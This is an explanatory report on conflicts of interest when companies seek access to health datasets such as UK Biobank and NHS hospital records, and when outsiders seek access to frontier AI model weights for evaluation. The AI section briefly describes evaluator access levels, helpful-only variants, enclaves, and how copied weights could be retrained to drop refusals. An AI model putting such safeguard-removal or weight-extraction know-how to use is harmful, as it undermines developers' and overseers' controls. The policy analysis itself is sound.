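# Commercial applicants and conflicts of interest in access to research data and AI model weights

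## How outsiders get access to sensitive data and model weights

Some research depends on material that its owners cannot safely publish, such as medical records or the inner workings of the most advanced AI models. The owners let selected outsiders use this material, and companies often apply. A data scientist at an insurance company might request the health records of half a million people to study which combinations of illness shorten life. An AI laboratory might ask a rival for its best model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, to study how it reasons. Both studies could be scientifically sound and both teams competent, but the insurer could also use its findings to price policies, and the laboratory could use what it learns to build a better competing product.

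The holder is the body that controls the dataset or model and grants or refuses access to it. The applicant is the organisation that asks for access, together with its named researchers. This section starts with health data because its holders have a fairly settled procedure for dealing with applicants, while most AI developers do not.

### The path of an application

UK Biobank, a British charity, holds health data on 500,000 volunteers recruited between 2006 and 2010. Its *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) describes the access procedure in detail, including a test open to commercial organisations as well as universities, charities and governments.

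The applicant's organisation registers first. It must have a track record of legitimate health research and operate from a country that is not under UK, US or EU sanctions. UK Biobank then vets the researchers. Each must be affiliated with a recognised research organisation, and UK Biobank staff run background checks and put every name through sanctions-screening software. An eligibility rule determines which organisations may apply at all, whatever they want to study.

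Project approval is a separate decision about whether a specific piece of research may go ahead. The applicant summarises the research, names the tier of data it needs, and agrees to publish its findings and return its results. It also confirms that the work is health-related and in the public interest. The second condition is a public-benefit test, which requires the work to serve the public and not only the applicant. Ethox, an ethics centre at Oxford, reviews applications, and UK Biobank's Access Committee sends some to an ethics committee or a panel of participants.

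An approved organisation signs UK Biobank's standard contract, which is not negotiable. The contract includes a purpose limitation, which means the organisation may use the data only for the approved project and may not sell them or pass them on. Its researchers then work with de-identified data on an online platform. These records have no names or other direct identifiers, but somebody might still be able to trace them to a person. The platform is a secure enclave, a controlled computing environment where outsiders can work on an asset without taking a copy away. Earlier, between 2012 and mid-2024, UK Biobank let researchers on more than 4,000 projects download the data to their own machines.

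Someone should check every file before it leaves an enclave to make sure it contains results and not participants' records. UK Biobank had no such check, and in April 2026 it learned that three listings on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace, were offering its participants' data for sale. In one case, a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had logged in with a colleague's credentials. In another, a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account. UK Biobank's research platform let researchers download their analyses, and they took out participants' records the same way. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. The lead institutions it named were all hospitals, so a ban on companies would not have prevented these leaks.

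UK Biobank closed the platform. *UKB-RAP*, by UK Biobank's chief executive Rory Collins (2026), announced a phased reopening from September, at first without downloads, then with downloads checked manually at limited capacity, and with automated checks by early 2027. UK Biobank estimated that checking everything by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. In November, the Chinese news outlet Caixin reported in *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) that UK Biobank would also review the identity, qualifications and data management of researchers and their institutions. The reopening is still under way, and the University of Manchester has invited its researchers to a December briefing on topics including what they can take off the platform (*UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*, 2026).

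At the last stage, publication, UK Biobank compares papers and patents with the approved application and checks the authors' names against its list of registered researchers.

### The Five Safes

UK Biobank arranges these steps under the Five Safes, a framework that grew out of a four-part version from the Office for National Statistics in 2003. In July 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care, in *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), set out how it expects holders to make genomic data available to approved users. That guidance centres on the Five Safes too, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026). In their usual sense the five are:

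- Safe projects: the research is a proper use of the data and serves the public.
- Safe people: the researchers have the skill, and the holder has reason to trust them, to follow the rules.
- Safe data: the records reveal no more about individuals than the research needs.
- Safe settings: the place where researchers work prevents unauthorised use and copying.
- Safe outputs: nothing that leaves the setting gives an individual away.

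A data holder can claim to follow the Five Safes framework while interpreting parts of it loosely. UK Biobank counted a contract with security requirements as its safe setting and a review of publications as its safe output, though that review comes long after a file has left. In March 2026, a month before the listings came to light, the privacy campaign group medConfidential objected in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* that the platform seemed to lack output checking and that nobody independent had assessed it against the Five Safes.

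None of the five headings mentions companies, but commercial status can matter under "people" and "projects". Under "people", a holder has reason to doubt the insurer as an organisation if its data scientist, however scrupulous, reports to managers who set premiums. Under "projects", the concern is who benefits. A study of early heart disease may serve the public if a hospital runs it, but mainly serve shareholders if an insurer runs it and keeps the findings to itself. A holder that objects to the people will tend to write an eligibility rule that excludes the insurer altogether, while a holder that objects to the project can refuse a pricing study and still approve the same insurer's next proposal.

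### Four conflicts of interest

The term "commercial" is too broad to describe what worries holders, because companies differ in what they stand to gain. Most of the concerns involve four conflicts of interest. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Conflict | When it arises | In health data | In AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use conflict | The applicant could profit by using the results against the people the data describe or against the public | An insurer raises premiums for people who resemble the participants who died early | A spyware seller studies a model's weak points and exploits them against the model's users |
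| Competitor conflict | The applicant competes with the holder and could profit from what it learns | A drug company asks another for trial records and learns which compounds to abandon | A rival laboratory works out from a model's weights how its developer built it |
| Findings conflict | The applicant or its funder gains if the research reaches a particular result | A manufacturer pays for a study of whether its own drug causes strokes | An evaluation firm, which tests models for a fee, hopes for repeat business from the developer it is judging |
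| Decision-maker conflict | Whoever rules on the application gains or loses by the answer | A member of an access committee owns shares in the company that has applied | A developer rules on a request from researchers who expect to show that its safeguards fail |

A secure enclave reduces copying. With a working output check, it keeps the insurer from taking records to its pricing department and the rival laboratory from running the model on its own computers. This greatly reduces the competitor conflict. It does much less to reduce the use conflict, because an insurer may not need the records. A finding alone, such as that some blood marker predicts early death, could be enough to change a premium, and enclaves are designed to let researchers take findings out.

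An enclave also can't stop researchers from remembering what they learn. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that evaluators who work for several AI companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The remedies apply to people rather than computers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests vetting evaluators and requiring a cooling-off period before they may join a developer's competitor, similar to the one-year restriction on certain senior bank examiners in the United States. It adds that an evaluator bound by strong enough terms might be less likely to leak information than the developer's own employees, who may be free to move straight to a rival.

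An enclave doesn't address how outsiders are paid or who decides on access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) calls for auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to be paid in ways that make them depend less on the companies they audit. The power to decide is a bigger problem in AI than in health data, because an AI developer rules on research into its own product, while UK Biobank is a charity that rules on other people's research. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) points out that developers choose who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that could lead to them losing access. A developer's conflict of interest in granting access can therefore create a conflict of interest in the researchers' findings, even if no money changes hands.

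### Model weights and the ladder of access

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and a computer combines them with a user's text to produce an answer. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without the developer's knowledge and can alter it, for instance by retraining it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer cannot recall the copy. Weights can also leak health data. UK Biobank's committee saw a reasonable prospect that users could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce those records, so an output check has to cover weights as well as tables.

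Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Access to closed models can be divided into five levels, from least to most access: the public interface, an interface with relaxed safeguards, the model's internal activations, the weights inside an enclave, and a copy of the weights.

An outsider using the public interface types prompts and reads answers like any customer. Safeguards can hide the model's capabilities, and limits on requests may leave a tester with too few answers for a firm statistical result.

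When the developer relaxes the safeguards, testers may get a "helpful-only" version, which was never trained to refuse requests, or they may be able to switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues class all this as black-box access, because the tester still sees only the model's inputs and outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that most third-party testing has consisted of querying model versions through a developer's interface, often before release, and that some testers have received helpful-only variants. In 2026, evaluators also worked on site at Anthropic and OpenAI, where they examined monitoring systems and the records of an incident.

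Internal activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing an answer. A tester who can read them can look for patterns that go with lying, or for abilities that prompting alone does not reveal. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues call this kind of limited access grey-box. Their term white-box access adds full control of the activations, as well as access to the gradients, which show how a change in each weight would alter the model's behaviour. The developer can provide much of this through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers, but deeper access carries more risk. A tester can infer details of a model's architecture from the probabilities it assigns to words, and with activations and gradients might recover some of the weights themselves.

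It is unclear how many outsiders get this depth of access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators without specifying what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues found that evaluators often get only black-box access. Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that many evaluators get direct access to weights for certain high-stakes tests, such as probing activations, but that these evaluators tend to have deep relationships with the developer, for example as its employees.

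The same paper contains the best evidence on weights inside a hardware enclave, a chip that encrypts everything in its memory and issues a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. The developer and the evaluator each check the fingerprint and approve the code. The developer then sends in the weights, the evaluator sends in the test prompts, and only the agreed results come out. A 2024 trial with the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic used GPT-2, an old and openly available model, and five rows of test data. In the new trial, Google put a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, into an enclave on its own cloud. AVERI, a non-profit auditing institute, tested it there with unpublished prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set.

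I'd read this trial, in which half of the paper's authors work at Google, as a real but partial success.

Google could not rebuild its software from open components in the time available, so AVERI could not inspect all the code, a limitation it knowingly accepted. Google's own services also signed and verified the fingerprint, so AVERI still had to trust Google for part of the protection the enclave was meant to provide. Whoever launches such an enclave can also turn it off. Moving the weights into an enclave changes who could copy what, but does not necessarily give evaluators more insight into the model. AVERI saw only prompts and answers, so it had less insight than a tester with access to activations.

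A different design would let people work on the weights directly. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes "weight enclaves", which are sections of a network with no outside connection, used for training models and studying their internals. Each enclave is inside a single building, and large transfers out of it must travel on encrypted physical media. The standard covers a developer's own operations, but an outside researcher could in principle work in an enclave too.

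The highest level of access is a copy of the weights. Trask and colleagues know of no external evaluator who has received an unencrypted copy of a frontier model's weights to keep a benchmark secret. Their statement covers only that purpose, so developers could have shared weights privately for other reasons.

An applicant who wanted such a copy would have trouble finding out how to ask for one. As far as public records show, no frontier developer had published an application process for its closed weights by December 2026. Brundage and colleagues report that when developers share non-public information, they typically use custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The rival laboratory would have to negotiate in private with its competitor, which would both write the criteria and apply them.

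## UK Biobank's equal terms for companies and the drug industry, 2003–2022

UK Biobank published a single set of access terms for all applicants before anyone could apply. A drug company fills in the same form as a university, must pass the same test and signs the same contract. Most arguments about this arrangement concern whether the terms stayed equal once only some applicants could pay for new data.

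The Department of Health, the Medical Research Council, the Scottish Government and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, set up UK Biobank to find out why some people develop a disease and others do not. It started with about £62 million, according to UK Biobank's *Further Information Leaflet* (2009). Its volunteers, aged 40 to 69, gave blood and urine samples, answered questions about their lives and let UK Biobank follow their medical records for decades.

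Commercial involvement in UK Biobank caused concern from the start. In June 2002 an MP asked who would own patents on gene sequences identified in the volunteers' blood, and a health minister replied that the policy was still out for consultation (Hansard, 2002). The next year UK Biobank published the first version of its Ethics and Governance Framework, which sets out how it must treat participants and their data. Some people feared at the time that companies would abuse the data, and Hagan reported in *UK Biobank reveals ethics framework* that the Framework banned the sale of DNA samples to private or commercial interests. Companies could still use the collection but had to apply like everyone else.

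### What the participants agreed to

Each volunteer agreed to a list of statements on a touchscreen and signed. Under UK Biobank's *Consent Form* (2006), they allowed the use of their records and samples for "health-related research purposes", even after they died or lost mental capacity. They gave up all rights to the samples and accepted that they would not benefit financially, for example if research led to the commercial development of a new treatment, so anyone who read that statement knew that businesses might profit.

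This is broad consent, in which people agree to a kind of research rather than to particular studies. UK Biobank's *Information Leaflet* (2010) warned volunteers that they could not permit some types of research and refuse others. Anyone willing to help universities but not drug companies had to accept both or stay out. According to *Consent and its discontents* (Barn, 2025), some people in the early consultations had wanted a right to opt out of individual studies. Participants had the right to leave altogether at any time without giving a reason, but UK Biobank could not remove their data from analyses already done.

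The main leaflet mentioned "commercial companies looking for new treatments", and the supplement said that drug companies and other health-based companies could use the data because this might help to identify new treatments. Barn argues that participants could easily have concluded that no other commercial use was allowed, which makes their consent to other uses doubtful. The argument is fair for a company like 23andMe, which sold genetic ancestry tests and obtained access twice in 2022. It also applies to the insurers that UK Biobank later approved, after telling participants that insurers would not get any individual's information. It hardly applies to drug companies looking for new treatments, because the leaflet gave that use as its example.

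### One test for every applicant

UK Biobank opened its data to researchers in March 2012, under rules already published in its *Access Procedures* (2011). The rewritten *Access Procedures* (2022) kept the same basic policy. Access is for bona fide researchers doing health-related research in the public interest. UK Biobank does not distinguish between charitable, academic, governmental and commercial applicants, or between British and foreign ones.

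The "bona fide" requirement mostly concerns a researcher's record. Under the 2011 rules, applicants supplied a CV, a list of publications and details of any complaints from the previous three years. A company scientist can do as well on these as a professor. The "health-related" requirement is loose, since UK Biobank accepts projects without a specific hypothesis as long as the applicant can define their scope.

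The public interest is the hardest of the three to define. The 2011 rules tied it to UK Biobank's founding purpose of improving the prevention, diagnosis and treatment of illness and promoting health throughout society, and applicants had to explain how their project would support this. This was easier for drug companies than for most applicants. The *Data Access Quick Guide* (2020), written for companies by the British drug-discovery organisation Medicines Discovery Catapult, states that developing commercial medicines and diagnostics counts as both health-related and in the public interest.

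On that reading, profit does not count against an applicant. A medicine that earns its maker billions can pass because patients get the medicine, and the company does not have to show that the public gets a fair share of the gain.

UK Biobank treats applicants equally, but it scrutinises contentious projects more closely, and requests for the stored blood and urine, which run out, more closely still. A company that uses up part of a sample leaves less for everyone else, so UK Biobank chose to make the results of any test on the samples available to everyone eventually.

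### The clauses that deal with commercial interest

UK Biobank charges researchers what it costs to serve them. In 2011 that meant £250 per application plus a variable amount for the data or samples. UK Biobank reserved the option of charging different kinds of researcher different rates, but in 2022 its data fees were still standard, so a multinational paid the same rates for data as a British university. Because the fees only cover costs, UK Biobank has no profit to gain from approving a rich applicant. Companies also pay very little for the existing data compared with what a successful drug is worth.

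The publication clause is meant to stop companies from keeping what they learn from the data to themselves. Applicants must use "all reasonable endeavours" to publish their findings within six months of finishing the project, and to publish a reasonable amount in the first three years. UK Biobank sees each paper two weeks in advance but cannot veto it. Applicants must also return their results data, meaning the data and methods another competent researcher would need to reproduce the findings. These are due six months after publication or twelve months after the project ends, whichever comes first, and other researchers can then use them.

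The 2022 rules limit this duty by letting applicants keep "other data", meaning anything the researchers generate that is neither a finding, nor the data behind one, nor a laboratory measurement agreed in advance. A drug company that examines hundreds of genes and drops most of them might well classify the failures as "other data", although its rivals would save money by knowing about them.

Nobody is supposed to receive preferential or exclusive access. UK Biobank watches for companies that join someone else's project to get the data. Every collaborating institution must register, sign the contract and do some of the research. If an application lists around ten or more institutions, UK Biobank may presume that some of them are not doing any research.

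Those who pay for new data are an exception. The 2011 rules let them use it for a "limited period" before anyone else. By 2022 this was a preferred access period of nine months, open to any researcher who funded an addition to the collection, such as laboratory tests, heart-rhythm recordings or repeat scans.

When a company pays to measure a substance in the stored blood, it measures the samples and sends the results to UK Biobank, which checks their quality. UK Biobank then releases a linking code that lets the company match each measurement to the rest of that participant's de-identified data. The company's nine months of exclusive use start at that point, and when they end, every approved researcher can use the measurements. In a large project, each batch of data has its own nine months. This order protects other researchers because the company can't tell which measurements belong to people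 who became ill until it has handed over good data.

Companies may apply for patents on inventions that come out of the research, but UK Biobank does not expect naturally occurring gene sequences, proteins or biochemical processes to become anyone's exclusive property. It makes no claim on an invention unless the owner uses the patent to restrict health research or access to healthcare unreasonably. If it judges that an owner has done this, it can demand a free, permanent and worldwide licence so that other approved researchers can use the invention in their own projects.

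In the 2022 rules, UK Biobank noted that it had not needed to invoke this right in the previous nine years. The threat may have been enough, or patents on UK Biobank discoveries may seldom have hindered other researchers. Nine years is too short a period to show much, because new medicines take a long time to develop. Tracking patents also takes work, and by 2024 applicants had to send UK Biobank a copy of any relevant patent within two months of its publication (UK Biobank, 2024).

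Unreasonable restriction of healthcare can trigger the clause, but the licence covers only approved researchers and their projects. It might not help a hospital that could not afford the resulting drug.

### What the drug companies paid for

UK Biobank had half a million blood samples but at first no full DNA sequences from its participants. Drug companies paid for much of the sequencing, starting with the exome, the small part of the genome that carries the instructions for making proteins.

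In 2017 the American company Regeneron and Britain's GSK funded the sequencing of the first 50,000 exomes, which Regeneron did in its own laboratory. UK Biobank gave the two companies nine months of exclusive access to the data and said this matched what it gave other researchers doing comparable work. In January 2018 AbbVie, Alnylam, AstraZeneca, Biogen and Pfizer promised $10 million each to speed up the rest. Pfizer reports that Takeda and Bristol Myers Squibb later paid the same, which brings the seven companies' total to $70 million, on top of what Regeneron and GSK spent. Regeneron said in a statement carried by the Lincoln Daily News that member companies would have exclusive access to the data for six to twelve months.

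UK Biobank announced at the time that the companies' money would give researchers everywhere the full set of exomes by 2019 instead of 2022. Other researchers had access to exomes from about 200,000 people by 2021, but UK Biobank did not announce the project complete until July 2022.

Sequencing the whole genome is a far bigger job, since the exome leaves out some 98% of it. The Medical Research Council paid for a pilot with 50,000 participants, and in 2019 UK Biobank announced £200 million for the other 450,000. Four drug companies (Amgen, AstraZeneca, GSK and Johnson & Johnson) paid half, or about £220 per participant. Wellcome and the government's research funding agency, UKRI, paid the other half. The companies were to get a first batch of about 125,000 genomes at the end of May 2020, nine months before anyone else, and a second exclusive period when the sequencing was complete.

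On that timetable, other researchers would have had their first genomes in early 2021. UK Biobank released the first 200,000 to them in November 2021 and the full 500,000 in 2023. The Wellcome Sanger Institute shared the sequencing with deCODE Genetics, a subsidiary of Amgen, so in both the exome and genome projects a company with early access also helped produce the data.

| Data | Who paid | What the companies got first | When other researchers got the data |
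|---|---|---|---|
| First 50,000 exomes | Regeneron and GSK | Nine months' exclusive access | March 2019 |
| Remaining 450,000 exomes | Regeneron, plus seven companies at $10 million each | Six to twelve months' exclusive access | In stages; project complete in July 2022 |
| 450,000 whole genomes, after a publicly funded pilot of 50,000 | Four companies, £100 million in total; UKRI, £50 million; Wellcome, £50 million | Nine months' exclusive access, twice | First 200,000 in November 2021; all 500,000 in 2023 |

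Drug companies also formed a consortium to measure proteins in participants' blood. Proteins show what the body is doing with its genes, and most drugs act on them. By 2023, approved researchers in universities, charities and companies could use measurements of about 3,000 proteins in more than 54,000 participants, according to UK Biobank's *Annual Newsletter 2023/24* (2023).

### Whether the bargain was a good one

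The funders see the arrangement as a trade. According to UKRI's *World’s largest genetic project unveils incredible new data*, companies invest heavily in the dataset in return for nine months' exclusive access, after which approved researchers around the world can use the results. There is some evidence of this wider use. By September 2019, six months after the first 50,000 exomes were opened, more than 100 research projects were using them.

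The claim that nobody else would have paid is harder to support. Public and charitable funders paid for half of the main genome project and all of its pilot, so they were clearly willing to fund sequencing. Without company money, they might have taken longer to find the other £100 million, or sequenced fewer people. The claim is stronger for the exomes, where companies provided the initial money.

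The other argument for letting companies in is that universities rarely bring a medicine to market by themselves. A drug target is a molecule in the body that a drug is designed to act on, and many targets prove wrong only after years of expensive trials. Genetic data can help companies choose better ones. If people born with a weak version of a gene rarely get heart disease, a drug that blocks that gene's protein might protect others. UK Biobank cites a finding by drug companies that targets with clear genetic support are twice as likely to lead to effective medicines. The companies had an interest in that finding, but they were also risking their own money on it.

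The most awkward objection is that UK Biobank went against its own promise. It told participants in the 2009 leaflet that "no one will be given exclusive or preferential access", but in 2019 it announced a nine-month "exclusive access period" for four companies. The Wellcome Sanger Institute, which did part of the sequencing, called this "preferential access" in *500,000 whole human genomes will be a game-changer for research*. The trade publication BioPharma Dive described the companies as paying around $120 million for exclusive access.

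UK Biobank replies that any researcher who funds new data can have the same nine months of early access, and that nobody loses access to anything already in the collection. Both statements are true, but the second is the better defence, since a university that waits nine months for a genome sequence is still better off than if the sequence did not exist. The first offers a rather formal equality, because few universities have £25 million to put into a sequencing consortium. UKRI and Wellcome contributed as much as the companies did without getting any early access for the academics they usually fund.

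Nine months of early access can matter a good deal in drug research, because a company can use the time to pick its targets and file patent applications before a competitor or a university has seen the data. The harm to science is probably modest, since the delay is short and the data do come out. But UK Biobank could have told participants plainly that whoever paid for new data would see them first, and the leaflets contain no such warning.

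Others object that participants get no share of the money. UK Biobank told participants this in the consent form, which ruled out any financial benefit, and its leaflet compared taking part to giving blood, which helps other people rather than the donor. It would also be hard to work out how much one person's record had contributed to a drug developed using half a million of them. The comparison with blood is imperfect, though, because blood donors do not usually hand over decades of medical records, and participants had no chance to bargain.

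The companies keep the profits. UK Biobank takes no royalty, even on a very successful medicine, and its rules do not require a company to offer the National Health Service a lower price in return for using its patients' records. The public gets published findings, returned data and possibly new treatments. UK Biobank argues that claiming a share of inventions would discourage the research it exists to support. That is plausible for small companies with uncertain prospects, but less convincing for a consortium that will pay £100 million for early access, since its members might have accepted a small royalty too.

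UK Biobank's board also had a mild conflict of interest. It approved the whole-genome project under the standard access procedures, and the project brought UK Biobank £200 million worth of sequencing. The board therefore had a reason to approve it even if no member gained personally. In 2011 UK Biobank had an independent Ethics and Governance Council to monitor decisions like this, but Barn points out that an in-house committee has since replaced it.

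### The tobacco exception

UK Biobank did not treat every industry alike. In an FAQ on its website, it said it thought it "virtually impossible" that an application from the tobacco industry could meet its requirements, and that researchers with direct or indirect tobacco funding were similarly unlikely to succeed. UK Biobank later removed the page, but *Asserting the public interest in health data*, by Metcalf and Sadowski, reproduces the passage.

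A tobacco company could easily propose health-related research, such as a study of which genes make smokers more likely to get lung cancer. University researchers study the same question, but from the 1950s the tobacco industry promoted the idea that only a genetically predisposed minority of smokers were at risk, which drew attention away from cigarettes. A technically sound study could serve that purpose as well as a bad one, so UK Biobank had to consider who was behind a proposal as well as its quality. It could do so because the 2011 application form required details of the project's funding.

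UK Biobank's position on tobacco does not quite contradict its equal-terms rule. It had promised not to distinguish between commercial and academic applicants, and a professor with a tobacco grant would have met the same resistance as a cigarette manufacturer. Formally, both would have failed the ordinary test, as not bona fide or not serving the public. But UK Biobank had announced the likely result for the whole industry before reading any proposals, which is close to an eligibility rule, even if approval remained theoretically possible.

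The reasoning behind the tobacco statement could extend to other businesses. Metcalf and Sadowski read the statement as an implicit admission that a company's motives matter, even when its project is about health. They apply this to insurers, while accepting that insurers do not set out to mislead the public as tobacco companies did. UK Biobank never put the statement into the main text of its 2011 or 2022 procedures, and neither version lists industries that it would presume against. Companies in other unpopular industries therefore could not tell from the published rules whether UK Biobank would hold their business against them.

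## care.data and the sale of hospital records, 2012–2016

Under care.data, NHS England, which runs England's health service, planned to copy part of each patient's GP record into a national database and link it to hospital records. Outsiders, including companies, would have been able to apply to use the result. The plan included nearly everyone in England unless they objected, whereas UK Biobank obtained signed consent from half a million people before any company saw its data. NHS England announced care.data in 2013, postponed it in February 2014 and abandoned it in July 2016.

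The NHS's sale of medical records to insurers, often given as the reason care.data failed, involved hospital records that an earlier NHS body had released under separate rules. The sale therefore may not fully explain the failure.

### What the NHS planned to collect

The Health and Social Care Act 2012 gave a new public body, the Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC), the power to collect patients' records and pass them on. NHS England could direct HSCIC to collect them from GP practices. In *Care.data and access to UK health records*, Presser, Hruskova and colleagues describe a monthly extraction of diagnoses, prescriptions, vaccinations, referrals and measurements such as blood pressure. Each record would carry the patient's NHS number, date of birth, postcode and gender so that HSCIC could match it to hospital data. HSCIC would leave out doctors' free-text notes and some sensitive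 entries, such as those on HIV, abortion and IVF.

HSCIC classed data as green, amber or red. Green data were totals and averages that anyone could see. Amber data were de-identified records with a pseudonym for each patient, and companies would mostly have wanted these. Red data identified patients, and HSCIC would release them only in exceptional circumstances, such as a public health emergency.

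Patients were included in the scheme unless they opted out through their GP. They could stop their data from leaving the practice, or let HSCIC have the data but not share them further. Tim Kelsey, the NHS England director in charge, defended the opt-out default by arguing that the people who most need health services are the least likely to opt in. An opt-in database would therefore have given planners the least information about those patients.

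In January 2014 NHS England began sending a leaflet to every household. When the Guardian reported that patient data would be for sale, the chief data officer replied in NHS England's *Response to Guardian story* that no data would be available for "selling or administering any kind of insurance" and that the NHS never profited from providing data. Drug companies, think tanks and other private firms could still buy data for other purposes if HSCIC approved.

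### What the actuaries did with 13 years of hospital records

In February 2014 NHS England postponed care.data for six months because patients had not had enough information about it. Days later, on 24 February, the Daily Telegraph reported that the Staple Inn Actuarial Society had obtained hospital records covering 47 million patients. The news provoked a strong reaction on social media, according to National Health Executive's *Patients’ hospital data sold to insurers* (2014).

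The society had only hosted a presentation of the research, which a working party of actuaries had carried out. Their professional body, the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), had paid for the data. *Extending the Critical Path* (Banthorpe, Cleverley and colleagues, 2013) openly states that its purpose was to help actuaries price critical illness cover, which pays out when a customer is diagnosed with one of a list of serious conditions. Seven of its eleven authors worked for reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers.

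The working party received about 188 million records covering hospital stays in England from April 1997 to March 2010. The records had no names, but a code linked each patient's stays. There were 47.5 million codes, probably somewhat more than the number of patients, because imperfect matching gave some people more than one.

With the linked stays, the actuaries could count each patient's first serious illness, which earlier working parties had only been able to approximate. This matters because a critical illness policy normally pays out in full once. If a man had a heart attack in 2005, cancer in 2008 and another heart attack in 2009, an insurer would have paid for the first and owed nothing for the others. The actuaries used ten years of records to find earlier illnesses and counted new cases from 2007 to 2009. For each condition their basic calculation was:

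$$I = \frac{A(1-B)}{1-C}$$

Here *A* is the rate of first cases in the whole population, *B* is the share of those cases in people who had already had another listed illness, and *C* is the share of the population who had already had one. *I* is the resulting rate among people who could still claim. For cancer in men aged 40 to 59, *I* was about 30 cases per 10,000 a year. The actuaries combined the rates for 36 conditions into a new table to replace one published in 2006.

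The actuaries also tested whether a customer's neighbourhood could help predict illness. The records included codes from two commercial systems, run by CACI and Experian, that classify postcodes by the kind of people who live there. The actuaries used two-thirds of the patients to sort the neighbourhood types into six groups, then checked the groups on the remaining third. Rates of heart attack, stroke and cancer rose steeply from the healthiest group to the least healthy. The actuaries concluded that such profiling "could refine Critical illness pricing bases".

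The Telegraph claimed that the actuaries had recommended higher prices for thousands of customers (quoted in Campaign4Change, *Hospital records of NHS patients sold to insurers?*, 2014). A Guardian story carried by the Gulf Times repeated a claim that premiums had gone up for most customers under 50. The IFoA (2014) replied that the paper did not recommend any change in pricing.

The IFoA was right on that point. The claim about under-50s may come from comparing the new table with the old one. For the 22 illnesses in both tables, the new rates were higher for men up to age 45 and women up to age 53. But the paper attributed much of the difference to the decision not to adjust for insurers' stricter definitions of illness, and left that adjustment to readers.

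In National Health Executive's *Lack of ‘scrutiny’ allowed patient data to be sold to insurers* (2014), an HSCIC spokeswoman conceded that its predecessor should have looked harder at the request. She denied that the actuaries had received full postcodes or dates of birth, or had used the data to analyse individual premiums. Her denial did not cover group pricing, although insurers set prices for groups and the actuaries had produced illness rates by age, sex and type of neighbourhood.

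This was a use conflict of the kind UK Biobank's critics feared. The IFoA argued in its defence that many consumers think accurate pricing is fairer, and that it helps insurers hold enough money to pay claims. Both may be true, but someone in an unhealthy neighbourhood could still pay more because of hospital records that nobody had asked patients to share for that purpose.

### A commercial cloud and a marketing consultancy

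More disclosures followed in March. The management consultancy PA Consulting had signed an agreement for de-identified hospital records in November 2011 and analysed them with BigQuery, a Google cloud service. In a statement reproduced in *Articles on care.data*, from the blog Information Rights and Wrongs, HSCIC said its predecessor had known about this and held written confirmation that no Google staff could see the data. Jon Baines, who writes the blog, asked the data protection regulator to examine whether the upload was lawful, since Google's servers might be outside Europe.

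The PA case mainly raised a question about safe settings, and the same question would have arisen if a university had put the same records on the same servers.

The other case was more clearly commercial. On 16 March the Sunday Times reported that a marketing consultancy working for some of the world's biggest drug companies had bought a billion hospital records. medConfidential's *Patching HSCIC's holes* (2014) names the firm as Harvey Walsh. Each stay or appointment creates its own record, and English hospitals produced about 100 million a year, so the number of patients was smaller than the number of records. But the MP Barbara Keeley told Parliament's Health Committee that firms like this advertised tools for following patients' hospital care over time.

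Harvey Walsh was also an intermediary. Some firms had commercial re-use licences, which let them build patient data into services for their customers. In April Keeley asked HSCIC's chair, Kingsley Manning, whether the public could know all the end users behind 249 organisations with such licences, and he said they could not. An access committee can judge an applicant's purpose, but HSCIC did not know who some of the eventual users were.

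### The Partridge review

In March 2014 HSCIC's board asked Sir Nick Partridge, a non-executive director who had run an HIV charity for many years, to review all the data its predecessor had released. The accountants PwC did the detailed work in six weeks, covering releases from April 2005 to March 2013. They counted any release that carried a potential risk of identifying people, including releases of de-identified records.

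*Review of data releases by the NHS Information Centre* (Partridge, 2014) found 3,059 data releases. Universities received 879, the Department of Health and the wider NHS 827, and private companies 588, about one in five of the total.

PwC checked roughly a tenth of the releases against the rules of the time. Its *Data Release Review* (2014) reports that 109 of the 118 releases tested for committee approval had a record of it. The other nine were all releases of hospital statistics. An outside contractor, Northgate, handled hospital releases until April 2009, and PwC found no proof of approval for any of the seven it tested from that period. It found proof for 28 of the 30 later hospital releases it tested.

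PwC concluded that the exceptions did not indicate "significant or systemic failings". That seems generous when the paperwork was missing for all seven Northgate releases in the sample, although that is a very small number and the approvals may simply have been lost. Partridge wrote more bluntly that it was unclear whether the data had always been released for appropriate purposes.

The review did not resolve people's main worries about companies, because PwC did not check whether recipients had used the data for the stated purpose, whether they had deleted them afterwards, or whether the list of releases was complete. Partridge offered some reassurance in a November update, HSCIC's *Review of data releases by the NHS Information Centre* (2014), which reported that the regulator had told HSCIC it had seen no evidence of anyone re-identifying patients in the cases it had investigated.

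PwC could not trace two of the releases to any recipient. The House of Commons Health Committee's *Oral evidence* (2014) records Partridge's explanation of both on 1 July. Northgate had created the record of one release by mistake, and no data had been released. The other release had gone to a cancer researcher whose name had been misspelled.

PwC also found nine medical studies still receiving data without the legal permission they needed for death records, and HSCIC suspended all nine. Universities and hospitals ran the studies, which included one on diet and cancer, so the clearest breach in the review did not involve a company.

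MPs objected to Partridge's statement that no individual had ever complained of a breach of confidentiality. Keeley described the case of Helen Wilkinson, an NHS practice manager whom a hospital had wrongly recorded as an alcoholic. The error reached a private company that had permission to receive patients' records, and Wilkinson withdrew from the NHS altogether.

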